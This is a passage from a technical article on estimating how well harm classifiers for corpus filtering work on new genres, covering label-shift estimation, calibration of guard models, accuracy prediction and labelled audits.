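
2. Replace π with the average of the adjusted scores.

Suppose the classifier gives only two scores, 0.64 to texts it flags and 0.023 to texts it passes. These are the shares of harmful comments in the two groups. In the first round π equals π₀, so the scores don't change, and their average over the scientific documents is 8.1%. This is the estimate from weighting comments on the flag alone. Since 8.1% is lower than the π₀ of 10%, the second round lowers every score a little, and the average falls to 7.2%. Later rounds give 6.7% and 6.4%, and the estimate settles at 6.0%.

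With only two scores, the method therefore gives the same answer as the formula. With finer scores, it is often more accurate. In the Amazon test with a 50-point difference, González and colleagues found an average error of 2 to 3 points for expectation-maximisation and about 9 for the formula. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on balanced samples from three medical datasets and tested them where the true prevalence was 20%.

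| Dataset | Expectation-maximisation | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% |

This comparison probably slightly understates how well the confusion matrix works, because the researchers estimated the matrix on the same examples they had used to train the network. A classifier makes fewer mistakes on examples it has already seen, so the correction would have been too weak. A corpus builder should measure the error rates on comments that the classifier wasn't trained on.

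*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) proves that expectation-maximisation also recovers the true prevalence under a slightly weaker assumption. For each text, the ratio of how common it is among harmful texts to how common it is among harmless ones must be the same in every genre. The error rates can then differ between genres. But the assumption fails for clinical papers, where a word such as "anus" is a weaker sign of abuse than it is in a comment, which is why a classifier wrongly flags them.

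### Impossible estimates and other checks

The classifier flags only 1.2% of the code files, so the formula gives a prevalence of (0.012 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or about −5%. Prevalence can't be negative, and chance can't explain the result, because the false positive rate measured on 9,000 harmless comments is accurate to within about half a percentage point. At least one of the two error rates must therefore differ between comments and code, so the label shift assumption is false.

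The failure also gives the builder some information about the errors. The flag rate is an average of recall and the false positive rate, weighted by prevalence, so at least one of them must be 1.2% or lower on code. If the classifier still flags harmful files at a higher rate than harmless ones, the false positive rate is at most 1.2%. The miss rate could be almost anything, because the classifier may be catching 80% of very few harmful files or 2% of many.

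The same thing happens with real data. Perspective flagged about 0.24% of the code review comments from which Sarker and colleagues drew their sample. Putting Perspective's error rates on their Jigsaw comments into the formula gives a toxic share of about −18% for the code review comments.

Many programs replace a negative prevalence estimate with zero. Lipton and colleagues do this with negative weights before retraining a classifier, which is sensible because a negative weight would reward the classifier for mistakes. But reporting the prevalence of harmful code as 0% hides evidence against the method used to estimate it. Expectation-maximisation also hides this evidence, because its estimates are averages of scores between 0 and 1. On the code files, its estimate would move towards 0% without ever becoming negative. Saerens and colleagues provide a significance test, but it tests whether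 prevalence has changed and assumes label shift.

Checking for impossible estimates is also a crude test. With this classifier, any flag rate between 5% and 80% gives a possible prevalence, so the test would not detect the problem if the classifier wrongly flagged three-quarters of a harmless genre.

A builder can check this more strictly with several thresholds, which should all give the same prevalence under label shift. Suppose a higher threshold catches 50% of harmful comments and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 6% of the scientific documents are harmful, it should flag about 3.9% of them. If it actually flags 7%, the formula gives a prevalence of 12%, which is inconsistent with the estimate from the first threshold. The median sweep, an established method, calculates the prevalence at many thresholds and takes the median. The spread of those estimates is also worth reporting.

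Lipton and colleagues propose a more general test of the same kind. The builder weights the labelled comments by *w*₁ and *w*₀, then compares them with the target texts on any chosen features. A difference much larger than sampling error is evidence against label shift. If the features include vocabulary or layout, comments will almost certainly fail to match papers, because a model can easily tell the genres apart. The estimate can still be accurate, since it requires only that harmful texts have the same score distribution in both genres and that harmless texts do too, so comparing the scores is the more relevant test.

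The scores can still match perfectly when more than the share of harmful text differs. Suppose no scientific document is harmful, but 6% of them are works on anatomy or hate speech whose scores are distributed exactly like those of harmful comments. The other 94% score like harmless comments. The classifier then flags 9.5% of documents at the original threshold and 3.9% at the higher one, which are the rates expected under label shift. Every check on the scores passes, and the builder reports a precision of 51% when the true figure is zero.

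### What recent methods improve

Much of the recent work makes the estimates more precise or easier to compute. In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) sort scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled examples, then estimate the prevalence together with the share of each class that falls into each bin. The final interval accounts for uncertainty from both the labelled and the unlabelled sample. In simulations and on book reviews, film reviews and antibody data, the intervals were usually narrower than those of existing methods and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The method also works with badly calibrated scores if they rank the texts correctly.

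*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method that takes examples in order, from those the classifier is most sure about to those it is least sure about, and updates the estimated prevalence after each one. The method needs a weaker form of calibration than expectation-maximisation does and was more accurate on two sets of images. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) derives estimators with the smallest possible variance in large samples, including for numerical outcomes.

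All three assume that the error rates are the same across genres. A builder whose 10,000 labelled comments already give an interval of 5.4% to 6.6% gains little from a narrower one.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) warns about using one set of error rates for two sources. It studies language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. If the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared, using one set for both creates a bias proportional to 1 ÷ (recall − false positive rate). In the running example, raising the actual false positive rate on papers by one percentage point would raise the estimated prevalence by about 1.25 points.

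In one of Fiedler's tests, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with a single set of error rates made the estimate much worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (recall exceeded the false positive rate by only 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38).

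Fiedler recommends measuring that difference separately for each source before sharing error rates, but finding no significant difference doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the judge showed no significant difference between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. The same check for harm classifiers would need labelled texts from each genre.

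### Two assumptions about the scores

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) puts label shift and its main alternative in one framework, which shows how much the choice between them matters. In the first phase, calibration, researchers label a sample of texts from a base dataset and fit a calibration curve. They may choose the sample partly by score. The curve and the distribution of all the base scores determine how many harmful and harmless texts there are at each score.

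In the second phase, extrapolation, the researchers run the classifier on a target dataset without labelling any of it. They then have to assume that something about the base dataset still holds:

- **Stable class-conditional densities.** The scores of harmful texts have the same distribution in both datasets, and so do those of harmless texts. This follows from label shift. A "mixture model" tries every possible prevalence and picks the one whose blend of the two distributions best matches the target scores.
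- **Stable calibration curve.** Texts with a given score are equally likely to be harmful in both datasets. A "probabilistic estimator" averages the calibration curve over the target scores. Covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee this, because different kinds of text can share a score.

Wu and Resnick connect the assumptions to how labels arise. A disease causes its symptoms, so label shift is a natural assumption in medicine. They suggest that on social media, a writer's words cause readers to see a comment as toxic, which fits the second assumption better.

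Simulations with base and target datasets of 20,000 items each show what happens when the assumption is wrong. Each simulation used labels for up to 2,000 base items and was repeated 1,000 times with new labelled samples. In half of the simulations, the class-conditional densities stayed the same while prevalence rose from 20% to 60%. In the others, the calibration curve stayed the same while high scores became more common. The estimates that used the correct assumption are in bold.

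| Property held stable | Classifier | True prevalence | Mixture model | Probabilistic estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional densities | Strong | 60.0% | **60.2%** | 52.6% |
| Class-conditional densities | Weak | 60.0% | **60.5%** | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | **58.2%** |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | **33.3%** |

With a weak classifier, the wrong assumption leads to very large errors. The probabilistic estimator underestimates changes in prevalence because a weak classifier's calibration curve is fairly flat, which keeps the estimate close to the base prevalence even when the scores change. The mixture model overestimates changes in prevalence because it attributes every change in the scores to prevalence. When the two classes have similar scores, it infers an enormous change in prevalence from even a modest shift in the scores.

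With a strong classifier, the estimate is off by only 3 to 7 points, and Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to use the best classifier available. In corpus filtering, however, an error of 3 points is tolerable if 60% of texts are harmful but makes the estimate useless if only 1% are. A classifier that works well on comments may also work poorly on court opinions, and the simulations didn't include such a change.

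### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick then used Perspective to estimate how common toxic comments were under news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in each week of 2022. For each of 15,564 stories, they took the same number of comments from each platform, so that a controversial story couldn't count for more on one platform than on another. The base data were about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Five crowd workers labelled each comment using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and each comment received the label that most of them chose.

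Their headline estimates of the share of toxic text are 12.93% for YouTube, 9.39% for Twitter/X and 7.75% for Reddit. The weekly estimates depended far more on the choice of assumption than on sampling error. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X came out more toxic than Reddit under the assumption of a stable calibration curve, but less toxic under the assumption of stable class-conditional densities. Treating the raw scores as probabilities gave much higher figures than either assumption on all three platforms.

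In May 2022, Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores, which happened to provide some evidence about which assumption was better. Wu and Resnick fitted a new calibration curve for the new version, using the same labelled comments from 2021. The mixture model's estimates still dropped sharply in the week of the change, whereas the probabilistic estimator's moved only slightly. Commenters probably didn't become politer on all three platforms that week, so the researchers favour assuming a stable calibration curve.

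They use this to derive a check that any builder could run without new labels. The builder calibrates two independent classifiers on the same labelled sample, then applies both methods to the target dataset with each classifier. If the two classifiers agree under only one method, that method's assumption is more plausible.

But the check is biased towards agreement, because the probabilistic estimator pulls every estimate towards the base prevalence. Two weak classifiers will therefore agree even when both are wrong. In the simulation where prevalence rose to 60%, two classifiers like the weak one would both have given about 24%. This pull may partly explain the steady estimates after May 2022, but the true prevalence is unknown because nobody labelled any comments from that year. Independent harm classifiers are also hard to find, because so many were trained on the same Jigsaw comments.

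This application was much easier than a change of genre. Wu and Resnick calibrated each of the three comment platforms separately, so they extrapolated only from one month to later weeks on the same platform. They needed to do this because a comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two. If the calibration curve differs even between comment sections under the same news stories, it is unlikely to stay the same between comments and novels.

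The labelled code reviews from Sarker and colleagues show the effect of label shift across a wider gap. About 20% of their sample was toxic. The estimates below combine the flag rates on that sample with the error rates on Jigsaw comments.

| Classifier | Estimated prevalence | Estimated precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 28% | 72% | 40% |
| DPCNN | 4% | 40% | 70% |

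The researchers had used Perspective's scores to choose the sample, which especially distorts the Perspective row. Still, both prevalence estimates are possible values, so neither would have looked wrong by itself. A builder who ran both classifiers would have seen that 28% and 4% can't both be right, but the precision estimates would have led them to trust the wrong classifier's flags.

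## Do the classifier's scores stay calibrated in a new genre?

Wu and Resnick assume a stable calibration curve, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability of harm in every genre. If this holds, a builder can estimate both error rates from the classifier's scores on unlabelled papers. Unlabelled papers can't confirm the assumption, but tests on labelled text from other sources give some idea of how much calibration varies.

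### Error rates from the scores alone

A calibrated score *s* is the text's chance of being harmful, and 1 − *s* is its chance of being harmless. Each flagged text therefore adds 1 − *s* to the expected number of false positives, and each unflagged text adds *s* to the expected number of misses:

expected false positives = sum of (1 − *s*) over flagged texts

expected misses = sum of *s* over unflagged texts

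The same sums over all texts give the expected numbers of harmless and harmful texts, so

false positive rate ≈ expected false positives ÷ sum of (1 − *s*) over all texts

miss rate ≈ expected misses ÷ sum of *s* over all texts

In an invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 papers and flags those above 0.5. Its scores are overconfident, meaning they are too close to 0 or 1.

| Papers | Share that are harmful | Score | Decision |
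|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 0.99 | Flag |
| 50 | 60% | 0.69 | Flag |
| 100 | 20% | 0.06 | Pass |
| 800 | 2% | 0.0004 | Pass |

With calibrated scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.02), the formulas give 36 misses among 111 harmful papers, and 25 false positives. The miss rate is 32% and the false positive rate is 2.8%. With the overconfident scores, they give 6 misses among 90 harmful papers, and 16 false positives. The miss rate is then 7% and the false positive rate is 1.8%.

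The estimated miss rate is affected more because nearly half the missed papers are in the bottom row. It depends on whether a score near zero means one harmful paper in 50 or one in 2,500, and most texts in most corpora score near zero.

### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the classifier's confidence in each decision, which is *s* for a flagged text and 1 − *s* for an unflagged one. The calculation sorts the decisions into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

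ECE = Σ (share of texts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

For the 1,000 papers above, ECE is 3.9%, which is low by the standards of the field, yet the estimated miss rate was 7% when the true rate was 32%. ECE stays low despite this error because it averages over all texts, and the scores of the 800 low-scoring papers are off by only about two percentage points each. A low ECE on a new genre is therefore not enough to justify a miss rate calculated from the scores.

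Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. It converts each score to log-odds, *z* = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), divides by a single number *T*, and converts back:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z* ÷ *T*))

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. The builder chooses the *T* that makes the labels of a held-out sample most probable. The overconfident scores in the example have exactly twice the correct log-odds, so *T* = 2 would correct them.

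Temperature scaling can correct excessive confidence, but a single temperature can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a false association between clinical words and abuse. Suppose that association leads a classifier to give harmless anatomy papers a score of 0.95. Even an enormous temperature would leave their scores just above 0.5, and the formulas would still count at least half of the papers as harmful.

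### Calibration on text from another source

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained BERT and a similar network, RoBERTa, on three language tasks unrelated to harm, then tested them on text from other sources. The first task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another (trained on SNLI, tested on MNLI, which covers several genres). The second is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing (trained on question pairs from the website Quora, tested on tweets). The third is to choose the best continuation of a passage (trained on SWAG, tested on HellaSWAG, which exploits weaknesses of such models). The table gives BERT's results. The scaled figures use a temperature fitted on the training source.

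| Training source → new source | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on new source after scaling | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 90.0% → 73.5% | 2.5% → 7.0% | 3.6% | 1.20 → 1.41 |
| Quora → Twitter | 90.3% → 87.6% | 2.7% → 8.5% | 7.2% | 1.34 → 2.91 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 79.4% → 34.5% | 2.5% → 12.6% | 12.8% | 0.99 → 3.61 |

Expected calibration error rose by a factor of three to five. On tweets it tripled although accuracy fell by less than three points, so a classifier can stay almost as accurate while its scores become much less reliable. The temperature fitted on the original source helped when the best temperature for the new source was similar, as it was for MNLI, but barely helped when the best temperature was much higher. A builder can't tell which case applies without labels from the new source.

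Two smaller networks without BERT-style pretraining had an ECE of 8.4% to 40.4% on the new sources, compared with 3.6% to 12.6% for BERT and RoBERTa. A FastText filter like Dolma's is more like the smaller networks, which is a reason to expect its calibration to be worse than that of BERT and RoBERTa.

Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards a target of 0.9 for the right answer instead of 1. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%. The method lowers confidence everywhere, which improves calibration where accuracy has dropped but worsens it elsewhere.

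*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of calibration on harmful text. It tested nine guard models on 12 datasets of chatbot prompts and responses. Average ECE ranged from 11% to 29%, depending on the model and on whether it was judging prompts or responses. Several models made most of their decisions with over 90% confidence.

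ECE varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 5.0% on XSTest, a set that contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 33.8% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. A Llama-based classifier from the HarmBench project had an ECE of 15.1% on HarmBench responses, which its developers had used to build it, and 52.5% on responses from another collection, WildGuardMix. A classifier can also be poorly calibrated on text similar to its training data. WildGuard's ECE was 19.7% on prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that supplied its training data.

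Calibration can differ even between responses from different chatbots. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses by Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses by Solar. These subsets contain only 69 and 45 responses, and small samples tend to inflate ECE, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard model on XSTest and used that temperature everywhere. This lowered average ECE by at most 2.2 points on prompts and 3.3 points on responses, and for one model, MD-Judge, raised it by 3.1 points. They also tried batch calibration, which needs only unlabelled text from the new source. It divides each text's probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" by their averages over the batch, then rescales them to sum to 1.

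Batch calibration would be a poor choice for a corpus. If the average score is 0.01, it changes a score of 0.01 to 0.5, because it treats the two classes as about equally common. In the tests, it raised Llama Guard 3's average ECE on prompts from 16.1% to 21.3%, and the researchers suspect that differences in prevalence caused this.

### Newer moderation models

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 short items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. The guard models had an average ECE of 13% on benchmarks with no known overlap with their training data. The general-purpose models averaged about 20%, but all were small open models, far weaker than the best current ones.

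An overall ECE can hide a large difference between harmful and harmless texts. Llama 3.1 8B had an overall ECE of 37% on a benchmark where half the items were harmful, but its ECE was 3% on the harmful items and 73% on the harmless ones. The second figure was high because the model flagged 85% of the harmless items, usually with high confidence. In a corpus where 1% of texts were harmful, its overall ECE would be about 72%.

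A well-calibrated classifier can still miss many harmful items. OLMo 2 7B had one of the lowest overall ECEs (12.7%) but missed 54% of harmful items. A program that gave every text the same score, equal to the true prevalence, would be perfectly calibrated but would not detect any harmful texts.

Fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in Hu's tests. This is much better than Liu and colleagues' result, but Hu fitted the temperature on half the items from seven benchmarks and tested it on the other half. The result shows that temperature scaling works when labelled items from the same sources are available, but Hu didn't test whether a fitted temperature transfers to other sources.

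Some newer designs start with better-calibrated scores. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) hide parts of a prompt or response and measure how well a model can fill them in when told that the text is safe and when told that it is unsafe. The difference between these two measurements gives the score. Their guard model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75% on benchmarks held out from training, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional guard model. However, the score is calculated as if harmful and harmless texts were equally common, so a builder would have to adjust it for a corpus with little harmful text.

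Guard models that reason before answering can have the opposite problem. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons first were at zero or one. With such scores, the formulas above would give almost no expected errors, however many the model actually made. By comparison, a guard model that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

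All of these results for guard models come from prompts, chatbot responses and other short items, not from papers, opinions or novels. Liu and colleagues left out Perspective and similar services because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. A calibration fitted on single sentences also may not hold for paragraphs, since Toxigen's scores fell sharply when researchers added the surrounding sentences.

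Larger tests of dataset shift have mostly used images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted test images and found that calibration worsened as the distortion grew, even after temperature scaling on clean images. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A corpus builder using this method would run five classifiers over every text.

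In their text experiment, the researchers trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts on ten other topics. None of its answers could be correct, so its confidence should have dropped sharply. Temperature scaling didn't noticeably lower it. On ad-click data, temperature scaling made the probabilities worse once the researchers had scrambled some of the features.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence

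A builder who wants only overall accuracy can use average confidence, the simplest method of this kind. The predicted accuracy is the average of the classifier's confidence in its decisions on the unlabelled texts. For the 1,000 papers above, this gives 97.8%, while the true accuracy is 93.9%. The gap equals the ECE of 3.9% because the scores are overconfident in every bin.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, uses the labelled source texts to correct for this:

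1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled source texts. In the running example, it makes 650 errors on 10,000 comments, or 6.5%.
2. Find the confidence cut-off that 6.5% of the comments fall below.
3. Report the share of unlabelled target texts below that cut-off as the predicted error rate. If 10% of papers fall below it, the predicted accuracy is 90%.

ATC doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. If a classifier doubles the log-odds of every text in both genres, the cut-off moves with the scores and the prediction stays the same. The prediction is accurate when the number of correct decisions below the cut-off equals the number of wrong decisions above it, so the texts below the cut-off don't all have to be errors. The cut-off is chosen to make these numbers equal on the source texts, but the builder can't be sure that they stay equal on the target.

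Garg and colleagues prove that average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, as long as only the misleading feature's link to the label changes. If the reliable feature's range also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy. ATC would also overestimate accuracy if a classifier flagged harmless anatomy papers with high confidence, because it would count those decisions as correct.

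The paper reports that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Eleven of the paper's 13 datasets consist of images, and the gains on the two text datasets were smaller. The table gives the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the source.

| Text | Average confidence | Best earlier method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
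| CivilComments, by identity group mentioned | 11.0 | 10.8 | 7.1 |

ATC was therefore about 1.4 to 1.5 times as accurate as the best alternative on text. The CivilComments row also gives the most direct evidence about the calibration of a comment classifier. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, so this toxicity classifier's ECE averaged at least 11% on the target comments, even though the researchers had calibrated it on other comments from the same collection. Moving from comments to court opinions is a much larger change than moving between comments within that collection.

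More recent work has also used images. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the classifier's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and use the blend in place of labels. Their average error across image datasets was 6.5 points, barely better than the next-best method's 6.7. They add that a temperature tuned on labelled source data often fails to transfer.

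### When harmful text is rare

Accuracy is a poor target to predict if only 1% of texts are harmful, because a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate. A classifier that catches 80% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones is more useful, but it is only 98.8% accurate.

Even a perfect prediction of accuracy would leave the miss rate unknown. If one text in 100 is harmful and accuracy is exactly 98%, the classifier makes two errors per 100 texts, and at most one of them can be a miss. The false positive rate must be between about 1% and 2%, but the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

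ATC is more useful when applied separately to flagged and unflagged texts, because the two accuracies and the flag rate together determine both error rates. Accuracy on flagged texts is precision, and accuracy on unflagged texts is the share that are harmless. The builder would set one cut-off using the 1,250 flagged comments, of which 36% are wrongly flagged, and another using the 8,750 unflagged comments, of which 2.3% are harmful.

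The results depend on the accuracy of the two predictions. The table uses the scientific documents, 9.5% of which are flagged, and assumes that half the flagged documents and 1% of the unflagged ones are actually harmful. The other rows show the effect of one wrong prediction.

| Predicted harmful, flagged | Predicted harmful, unflagged | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 1% (correct) | 5.0% | 16% |
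| 43% | 1% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 50% | 2% | 5.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 8% | 5.4% | 60% |

An error of seven points, about ATC's average on CivilComments, is tolerable for flagged documents. For unflagged documents, an error of even one point nearly doubles the estimated miss rate. Splitting the texts into these two groups can therefore give a usable estimate of the false positive rate, but not of the miss rate. Garg and colleagues tested ATC only on overall accuracy, so its errors on each group could be larger or smaller than these.

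### Recalibrating with labels

The most direct remedy is to label some texts from the new genre and recalibrate on them. Liu and colleagues tried this with 100 labelled prompts from WildGuardMix. The table gives each guard model's ECE on other prompts from that collection.

| Guard model | No scaling | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 WildGuardMix prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
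| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

A hundred labels from the right source reduced the calibration error far more than 450 from another, but the remaining error is still large. Liu and colleagues searched only for temperatures up to 5, and some of Hu's models needed as much as 9, so a higher limit might have reduced the error further. Changing the temperature probably can't remove all of the error, because Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts in this collection and no temperature can raise their scores above 0.5.

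Platt scaling can shift the scores because it adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them. If only 10% of the papers that score 0.9 are harmful, subtracting 4.4 from the log-odds turns 0.9 into 0.1. But fitting it requires labels, and labeling a random sample is inefficient when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, 100 random papers contain one harmful paper on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Liu and colleagues hardly faced this problem, because about 44% of the WildGuardMix test prompts are harmful.

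A builder with labels from several genres could instead fit one correction on all of them and hope that it carries over to a new genre. A sensible test is to leave out each genre in turn, fit the correction on the others, and measure ECE on the one left out. This shows how badly the correction does on an unfamiliar genre, but five labelled genres give only five measurements, and a novel may be unlike any of those genres.

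Garg and colleagues tested a related idea on images. They used labelled examples of many kinds of distortion to fit a correction to a method that predicts accuracy from the change in average confidence. They then tested the corrected method on images of animal varieties that were not in the classifier's training data. The correction reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 24.4 points to 13.3. ATC, which used no labels from the distorted images, had an error of 10.2 points. Fitting the correction on several kinds of shift therefore helped with a new kind, but not enough to make the estimates accurate.

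Multicalibration asks for calibration within many overlapping groups at once. The groups might be texts with a quotation, texts with an anatomical term, legal texts and texts over 1,000 words. Among texts in any one group with scores around 0.8, about 80% should be harmful. A typical algorithm works as follows:

1. Search the labelled texts for a group and score range in which the average score differs from the share of harmful texts by more than a set tolerance.
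2. Shift the scores of all texts in that group and range by the difference. If texts with quotations average 0.85 but only 40% are harmful, subtract 0.45.
3. Repeat until no such group remains, because a correction for one group can upset another that overlaps it.

Calibration within each group would be valuable if a new genre were just a different mixture of the same groups. A classifier calibrated separately on texts with and without quotations would stay calibrated even if quotations became more or less common, as long as texts in each group and score range were as likely to be harmful as before. This condition is much weaker than requiring one calibration curve for all texts.

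Multicalibration needs enough labels in every combination of group and score range, so the rarest combination determines how many texts must be labeled. Comments alone can't supply these labels because they overlap so little with papers. For example, a group for clinical prose, which would separate medical uses of a word from insults, would contain very few comments. None of the studies of guard models above tried multicalibration, so its benefit for harm classifiers in a new genre is still theoretical.

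## How many new labels does a direct audit need?

Recalibrating a classifier on a new genre already requires some labelled texts from that genre. A direct audit uses such labels to measure the classifier's error rates. The builder draws a random sample of target texts with known sampling probabilities, people judge each text against the harm definition, and the builder counts the classifier's mistakes. Every label comes from the target genre, so the estimate doesn't depend on any similarity between papers and comments. The number of labels needed depends mostly on which error rate the builder wants to estimate.

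### An audit of the scientific documents

In the running example, the classifier flagged 95,000 of one million scientific documents. Suppose the builder labels a random 400 of the flagged documents and a random 1,600 of those that passed, then scales the counts from each sample up to the full size of its group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 95,000 | 905,000 | 1,000,000 |
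| Labelled | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Found harmful | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Estimated harmful documents | 3,090 | 2,260 | 5,350 |
| Estimated harmless documents | 91,910 | 902,740 | 994,650 |

Precision is 13 ÷ 400, or 3.3%. The false positive rate is 91,910 ÷ 994,650, or 9.2%, and the miss rate is 2,260 ÷ 5,350, or 42%. The estimates made without new labels were far from these figures.

| Method | Prevalence | Precision | False positive rate | Miss rate |
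|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments weighted on the flag | 8.1% | 64% | 3.7% | 25% |
| Label shift | 6.0% | 51% | 5% | 20% |
| Audit | 0.5% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 42% |

Deleting the flagged documents would remove about 30 harmless papers for each harmful one. Labeling even 50 of the flagged documents would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 2 of the 50 were harmful, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from about 1% to 13%, which rules out both 51% and 64%.

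### Intervals when harm is rare

The textbook interval for a share *p* measured on *n* texts is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For the 4 harmful documents among 1,600, it runs from 0.005% to 0.49%. The lower end is implausible, because a true rate of 0.005% would almost never produce four harmful documents in a sample this small. If the sample contained no harmful documents, the formula would give an interval of zero width.

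The Wilson interval behaves better with small counts. It includes every true rate for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from that true rate and not from the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

[*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

For 4 out of 1,600, this gives an interval of 0.10% to 0.64%. The interval extends further above the 0.25% estimate than below it because the true rate can't be less than zero.

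If a random sample of *n* texts contains no harmful ones, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate of harmful text at about 3 ÷ *n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no harmful text in the sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the limit. For example, if none of 300 texts is harmful, the upper limit is about 1%.

Finding no harmful files in an audit can be weak reassurance. Suppose a builder labels 300 unflagged source files and finds none that are harmful. The harm rate among unflagged files could still be 1%. In a collection of a million files, that would mean almost 10,000 harmful files missed, nearly as many as the 12,000 files the classifier flags. The audit would be consistent with a miss rate of zero or close to 100%.

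*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which audits a model that finds pregnancies recorded in police crash reports, has the same difficulty estimating the false positive rate. The model produced no false positives on 27 labelled reports without a pregnancy. The paper describes this as a loose bound, and by the rule of three the upper bound on the rate is about 11%.

### Misses use up the labels

The 400 labels on flagged documents narrow the false positive rate to between about 9.0% and 9.4%. The classifier has scored every document, so the builder knows the exact flag rate, which is 9.5%. Because nearly all the documents are harmless, the false positive rate must be close to the flag rate.

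The miss rate is much less certain, even though four times as many labels went to unflagged documents as to flagged ones. The Wilson interval implies that between about 880 and 5,800 of the unflagged documents are harmful. Since the classifier caught 3,090 harmful documents, recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 78%, and the miss rate from 22% to 65%. Including the uncertainty in precision widens the range for recall to roughly 31–81%.

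Only harmful texts can be used to estimate recall. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point about programs that scan the records of AI agents for rule violations: how precisely recall can be estimated depends on the number of labelled violations, and a random sample contains few when violations are rare.

To measure a recall of 58% to within 10 percentage points, a builder needs about 94 harmful texts. At a prevalence of 0.5%, finding that many requires labeling about 17,600 randomly chosen texts. Sampling flagged and unflagged documents separately, in the best proportions, reduces this only to about 14,900, because most of the effort still goes into finding rare misses among 905,000 documents.

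### Sampling by score band

Most harmful texts that the classifier misses probably score just below the threshold. The builder can therefore find them with fewer labels by dividing the unflagged documents into score bands and labeling a larger share of the bands where misses are likely.

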